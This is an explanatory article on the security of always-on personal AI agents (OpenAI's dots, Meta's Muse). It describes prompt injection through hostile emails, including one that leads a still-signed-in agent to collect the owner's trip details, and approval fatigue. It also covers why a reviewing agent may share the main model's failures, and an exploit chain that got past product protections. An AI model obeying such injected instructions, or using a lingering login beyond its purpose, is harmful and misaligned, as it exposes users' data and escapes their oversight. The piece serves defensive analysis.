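Both companies rely partly on the user to stop what the other protections miss. When a sign-in is needed, a dot's user sees the website's address and the saved login. With the "Always ask" setting, which may be on by default or chosen by the user, the dot also needs permission before it opens each new site. OpenAI offers "Always allow" too but does not recommend it.

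An address helps the user spot a fake bank website, but it doesn't show why the dot requested the site. If a stranger's email suggested a genuine travel site, the user would see the same address as if the dot had chosen the site itself. To judge the request properly, the user would also need to know that the suggestion came from an email and who sent it.

A sign-in approval may also cover more than the user intends. Suppose the owner of the morning-mail assistant lets a dot sign in to an airline's website to check one flight. That night, the dot reads a hostile email with instructions to collect details of the owner's other trips. The dot is still signed in, so it doesn't need to ask for the login again. The rule about payments and bookings would not apply, because looking up a trip is neither. As in Dongol's example of an approved email, the permission outlasts the purpose for which the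 user gave it.

Asking for approval at every step would close this gap, but Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent requests frustrated Codex users and often made long background sessions impossible. Some users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the limits. Requesting approval too often can therefore leave people with less protection than requesting it occasionally.

A sample of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI illustrates the problem. Of these, 9,280 took place in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the seven, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three actions led to a question for the user.

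If the reviewing agent's decisions were right, a person asked to approve all 720 actions would have had reason to refuse only about one in a hundred. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. Auto-review avoids this by asking roughly 200 times less often in ordinary use.

However, the 99% approval rate doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues write that the system catches "many" such actions, and they report good results in tests with dangerous ones, but those tests involved coding agents. An attempt to read a stored password looks suspicious in code, but forwarding an invoice to a colleague is routine office work, so a reviewing agent that performs well on Codex could perform worse on mail.

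An always-on agent also needs a way to handle actions that require approval while its user is asleep. It can hold them until morning or let a reviewing agent decide. If it holds them, the user wakes to a batch of requests and may be tempted to approve them all at once. Using a reviewing agent saves time, but no person can correct its mistakes before a message goes out.

Both products also let users check what the agent has done. Dots have an Activity view that lists the steps of each task, and Muse keeps a record of past and planned actions. A user could catch a planned action before it happens, but checking the record afterward will not reverse an action such as sending an email.

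The record also may not reach everyone affected. An employee can connect Muse to a work mailbox, and Columbus found no central view where the company's security team could see what Muse had access to. Some companies track connected apps through OAuth, a standard permission system, but an employee who gives Muse a separate access key would bypass that tracking. An agent could then be reading mail from outside the company without the company knowing.

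### The case for layers and the doubts about it

Meta justifies its layers by arguing that no model is perfect. Sheasha writes that any such agent will make mistakes and sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, so Meta designed the system to assume that the agent may already be under attack. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its protections against malicious instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

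This is a sensible approach, because one layer can catch what another misses. Suppose a model follows one hostile instruction in 500, and a separate check misses one harmful action in ten. If the two fail independently, one attack in 5,000 succeeds. But an email that leads the model to treat a request as routine may have the same effect on the check. If the check misses every harmful action that results, one attack in 500 still succeeds. Fixed code adds more protection in this case because persuasive wording doesn't affect it, though it can still have gaps, as the NebuSec chain showed.

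Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to have a personal AI agent but doesn't trust Muse, dots or any other commercial one with his email, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies released these products too quickly, without enough security. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that some of the fixes made before Muse's launch were "half-baked", and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta told Koebler it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

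One person's account of colleagues' opinions is weak evidence of how likely a breach is, even though the source at Meta had seen the repairs firsthand. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. The NebuSec chain is stronger evidence because it got past the protections in the finished product, though one successful chain doesn't show how often attacks would succeed.

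The companies' claims need figures too. Meta expects its safety systems to make Muse's mistakes "much less frequent" and much less damaging, but gives no rate. Figures for Sentinel would have to include the share of harmful actions it blocks after an attacker has hijacked the agent, and the share of legitimate actions it blocks by mistake. In OpenAI's email test, no attacks on a dot succeeded, but that result cannot show how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the separate check. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the check with a dot that was already following an attacker's instructions.

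Until such figures exist, users can judge the fixed limits more easily than the models' decisions. Xcelcor suggests starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank's website for later. For the morning mail, a user could let the agent read, label and draft messages, and keep it signed out of any account the task doesn't require.
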